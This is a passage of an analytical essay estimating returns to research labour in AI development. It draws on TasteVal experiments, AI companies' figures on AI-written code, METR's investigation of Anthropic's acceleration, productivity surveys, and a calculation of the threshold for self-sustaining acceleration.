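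The steeper trend doesn't prove that returns to labour are increasing, because a point on that index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research labour. The trend may have steepened because developers started to train their models for this kind of work. Also, only a few models are above the expert baseline. Still, if human experts were close to a ceiling, it would be hard to explain why models improved faster as they reached expert level.

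TasteVal also gives some support to the AI Futures Model's treatment of taste as a multiplier on whatever experiments a company can run. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short at different points, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 from 10 hours of computing to the full 40. However, the Researchers had planned for 40 hours and might have worked differently if they had expected only 10.

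The results for the speed of labour look more like the curve for a team that spends much of its time waiting. A typical model run in TasteVal took 48 hours, and the chip was busy for 40 of them. If everything in the other 8 hours went ten times faster, the run would take 40.8 hours, only 1.2 times faster. If it went ten times slower, the run would take 120 hours, or 2.5 times as long. A slowdown therefore affects the run's length more than an equal speedup does. The calculation is rough, because it ignores any thinking done while the chip is busy and assumes that the experiments stay the same.

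A fast researcher can think while it waits for results, and so may run different experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with a version of Opus 5.0 that could not sit idle until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to write down predictions and the results that would make it abandon an experiment. On six tasks, it was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at its highest thinking setting, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. The difference between the ordinary version's settings was larger, with a multiplier of 0.58 when it thought least and 1.29 when it thought most.

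The two figures for Opus 5.0 differ by a factor of 2.2, although both versions had the same amount of chip time. So extra thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, at least up to the amount of thinking Opus 5.0 does at its highest setting. This result is relevant to the suspicion, raised by the reader of Greenblatt and Lifland's essay, that thinking time has steeply diminishing returns.

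These experiments test the number of workers less than any other part of labour. In TasteVal, one Researcher works on one chip, and in the speedrun study METR ran agents separately. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka come closest to testing it, because they measured the benefit of keeping the best of three independent attempts. A single run typically raised the program's accuracy score from 0.715 to about 0.74, and keeping the best of three added another 0.008, so three agents improved the program by roughly a third more than one. But the three agents also used three times as much compute, and they could neither share what they learnt nor interfere with each other.

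None of these experiments varied the number of researchers and the amount of compute separately, so they cannot show how severe the parallelisation penalty is. TasteVal could be adapted to measure it. Groups of one, ten and a hundred Researchers could each get 40 hours of chip time and discuss each experiment before sending a single description to the Coder. Repeating this with 4 hours and 400 hours would show whether larger groups gain more when they have more compute.

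## What has the growth of AI labour inside companies shown?

Since 2025, AI companies have given their researchers agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes decide what to try next. These agents add a great deal of research labour, but companies did not introduce them as a controlled experiment. Every leading company uses them, so none can serve as a comparison, and compute kept growing at the same time. To measure returns to labour from this change, researchers have to estimate how much labour the agents added and how much faster algorithms improved because of it.

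### The companies' own figures

AI systems wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports using it in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or generating research ideas.

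In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

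Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been 1 per cent or less at the start, and it could still be small. The quality of AI labour has improved too. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

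These figures are all self-reported, and outsiders can check few of them. METR, which has reviewed some of Anthropic's claims about automated research, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR later judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

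None of the figures measures the labour input that a production function uses. If AI writes 80 per cent of a company's code, it may still do much less than 80 per cent of the research. People also write programs they would not have bothered with before, because AI makes coding easier.

### Public models and internal ones

Progress has hardly accelerated, judging by publicly released models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI systems into one score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

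For an investigation published on 5 November 2026, METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with staff. By contrast with the evidence above, it found that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

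METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of it.

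Unreleased models account for part of the difference between the two pictures. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that including such models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to about 1.9. He also reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

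The choice of baseline may explain another part. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. The fourth showed no acceleration.

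Suppose Anthropic's models improved at one rate until February 2025, when it released its first reasoning model, and at twice that rate from then on. The average rate over METR's baseline period would be about 1.4 times the earlier rate. If the new rate continued after October 2025, progress would appear about 1.4 times faster than in the baseline period, although the rate had not changed since February. METR does accept that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

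Outside readers can't settle this from the published report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts as a way to avoid giving other developers a road map. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it’s hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

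### Why a steady trend need not mean low returns

Before METR's report came out, someone could have argued that AI labour had grown enormously while the pace of progress stayed about the same, so labour must have low returns. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), made a related case against a runaway acceleration. Noahpinion, the blog that published it, summarises his reasons as follows:

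1. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of research.
2. Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in AI capability should speed it up by less than the last.
3. Faster progress will therefore require exponentially more compute and money.
4. There is no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

The first reason weakens the argument for low returns to labour. If AI can do only short pieces of research, the agents have added much less labour than the figures for code suggest. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding could at most double the output of a researcher who used to spend half her time on it. One would then expect a small effect on progress even if labour is very valuable.

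The third reason concerns how quickly ideas become harder to find, which is β in Jones's formula. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a similar point, that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last. Their claim is about β and doesn't establish λ, the effect of extra labour now.

Because ideas get harder to find, AI may also be contributing a lot even if progress stays on a steady trend. If research inputs had been tripling every year and then only doubled each year, Jones's formula implies that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would eventually fall by 37 per cent. If AI labour exactly made up for this, the index would stay on its old trend. This possibility is hard to test because nobody knows whether progress would have slowed without AI.

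New methods also take time to reach a released model. After a method passes its tests, the company still has to complete a training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more, and then test the finished model. Most of the improvements in a model released in September may therefore come from work done in the spring, when Claude completed only a few per cent of Anthropic's research on its own.

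Growth in compute complicates the trend in the other direction, since more chips would have sped up progress even without more labour. For example, Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos's strong results were a single data point and might come from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's finding on compute answers this concern for Anthropic's index as a whole, although it covers training compute and not the compute used for experiments.

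The index may also miss some gains because it measures what models can do. A method that halves the cost of running a model without changing its answers doesn't raise the score. Infobae also reports METR's concern that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and may overstate improvement on other tasks.

METR's report is the most direct reply to Naam's fourth reason. Noahpinion quotes another from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026, partly by persistently pursuing easy gains. The comparison is weak on the point that matters most here, because a mathematician can check a proof without a cluster of chips. Easy gains can also run out, as they did for the agents in METR's NanoGPT study.

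### How much more researchers produce

The best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, choosing at random whether they could use AI on each one. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of the results. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

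AI systems have improved much since then, but the misjudgement is still relevant to surveys. The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overstated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. METR later tried to repeat the measurement, but developers' refusing to work without AI made the results less reliable.

Surveys are easier to run. METR's survey of technical workers (2026) asked separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of their work. The distinction matters because someone might use an agent to make ten charts in the time one used to take, when only the first was worth much. Cunningham and colleagues put the reported gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic staff gave a figure of about 4 in the document published with Mythos Preview.

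By October 2026, Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated a much smaller speed-up, about 1.6 times, for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic shortly before the Mythos announcement.

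Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on self-reported productivity by starting from the amount of code Anthropic produced. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there produced, though he says others at METR disagree.

A simple version of this calculation assumes that researchers once spent half their time coding and now divide their time to get the most research done. If coding and other work combine according to the CES formula, eight times as much code means 2.7 times as much research when σ is 0.5, 2.8 times when σ is 1, and 2.9 times when σ is 2. The result barely depends on σ because the calculation starts from the amount of code people chose to write. As a comment on Kwa's note explains, if the two kinds of work were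 useful only in a fixed ratio, even instant coding could at most double the output of code.

The calculation depends much more on two other assumptions. If coding originally took a quarter of researchers' time instead of half, the gain at σ = 1 falls from 2.8 to 1.7. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person for the same job, useful code has increased only fourfold, and the gain falls to 2.0.

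Evidence from the wider software industry suggests that much additional code may achieve little. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Something other than writing code must have limited releases, perhaps review, testing or decisions about what to build. If an AI company's research scaled with its code as releases did in this study, eight times as much code would mean only about 1.7 times as much research.

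### Putting labour and progress together

METR's estimate is for capabilities, which improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms must account for all of the acceleration, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by a larger factor than overall progress did.

Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, close to the long-run trend that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year. If AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it made total progress about 1.7 times as fast, so algorithmic progress must have become about 2.7 times as fast. If algorithms had already been improving tenfold a year, their progress would have become 2.2 times as fast. For a 1.3-fold acceleration, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.4 to 1.6.

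The central estimates, in which AI labour made algorithmic progress 2.2 to 2.7 times as fast, are too high to fit strong asymmetry. In the balanced CES case with σ at 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double the rate of progress. If the central estimates are right and other inputs stayed on trend, AI research cannot be on that curve. But the low estimates are compatible with it, and the central ones depend on METR's guess about AI's share and on growth rates that may not apply to Anthropic.

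For each estimate of extra labour, the table gives the implied elasticity, averaged over the increase. The estimates come from different months, so the comparison is rough.

| Evidence on labour | Increase in labour | Elasticity if algorithmic progress became 2.5 times as fast | Elasticity if it became 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI* | 1.6 times | 1.9 | 0.9 |
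| Merged code, with half of time on coding and σ = 1 | 2.8 times | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview | 4 times | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic staff in October 2026 | 12 times | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the staff's claim of a twelvefold gain is right, labour has fairly low returns, because so much of it produced only a moderate acceleration. If AI has added much less labour but METR's estimate of progress is right, returns are high. An elasticity of 1.9 would mean that labour speeds up progress more than proportionally, which is hard to believe, so at least one of the two estimates in that row is probably wrong.

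We cannot tell from these averages whether the curve is flattening. Making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast would take 2.25 times the labour under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, and 3 times the labour under the flattening curve. Estimates of the increase in labour range from 1.6 to 12 times, which is much too imprecise to distinguish the two.

METR also looked directly for the causes of flattening and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the view that experiment compute is already a severe limit, since METR saw data that other researchers have lacked. But METR was not confident in its conclusion, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic removed the supporting analysis.

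### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Even a large speed-up from AI labour could stop growing once companies stop adding chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in those outside inputs. In their model, this requires

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1.

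They set the first term, the ratio of growth rates described in the section on hiring and spending, at 1. For the third, they use the relationship between training compute and scores on Epoch AI's index, which implies that making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. The third term is therefore 6.5 when capability is measured on this index. The middle term must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

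Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate from recent history. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI had made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive by the time Opus 4.8 came out, as the engineers reported, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, a gain of 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

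The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain per point needed | Gain per point estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, not three | 7% | 9% |
| Better algorithms raise capability half as much as extra compute does | 31% | 9% |
| AI doubled engineers' productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
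| Labour accounts for a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Productivity gain was 1.3 times after 8 points and 4 times after 16 | 15% | 15% over the last 8 points |

The answer changes in the second row because a higher return to research lowers the threshold below the estimate. The two rows before the last show how much the estimate depends on treating engineers' own reports as a measure of total research effort, even though writing code faster does not by itself make experiment compute more productive. In the last row, the average gain is still 9 per cent per point, but most of it came recently, so the current gain is at the threshold.

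Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the middle term without surveys, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by γ, which measures the value of better AI systems relative to more copies of them. Estimates of γ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. If γ is still in this range, companies would have to spend between half (at 0.3) and all (at 0.15) of their research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. Companies do not publish this share.

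Naam thinks the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Neither estimate settles whether returns to labour are asymmetric, because even if labour were very valuable, the loop would be weak if each new model added little to the labour a company already had.

The newest staff reports could put Anthropic on either side of the threshold. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's latest internal model, a gain of more than 15 per cent per point if the two models are less than five points apart, or about 7 per cent if they are ten points apart. Someone with Anthropic's unpublished scores could already do this calculation, but the result would still rest on informal polls that METR considers very weak evidence.
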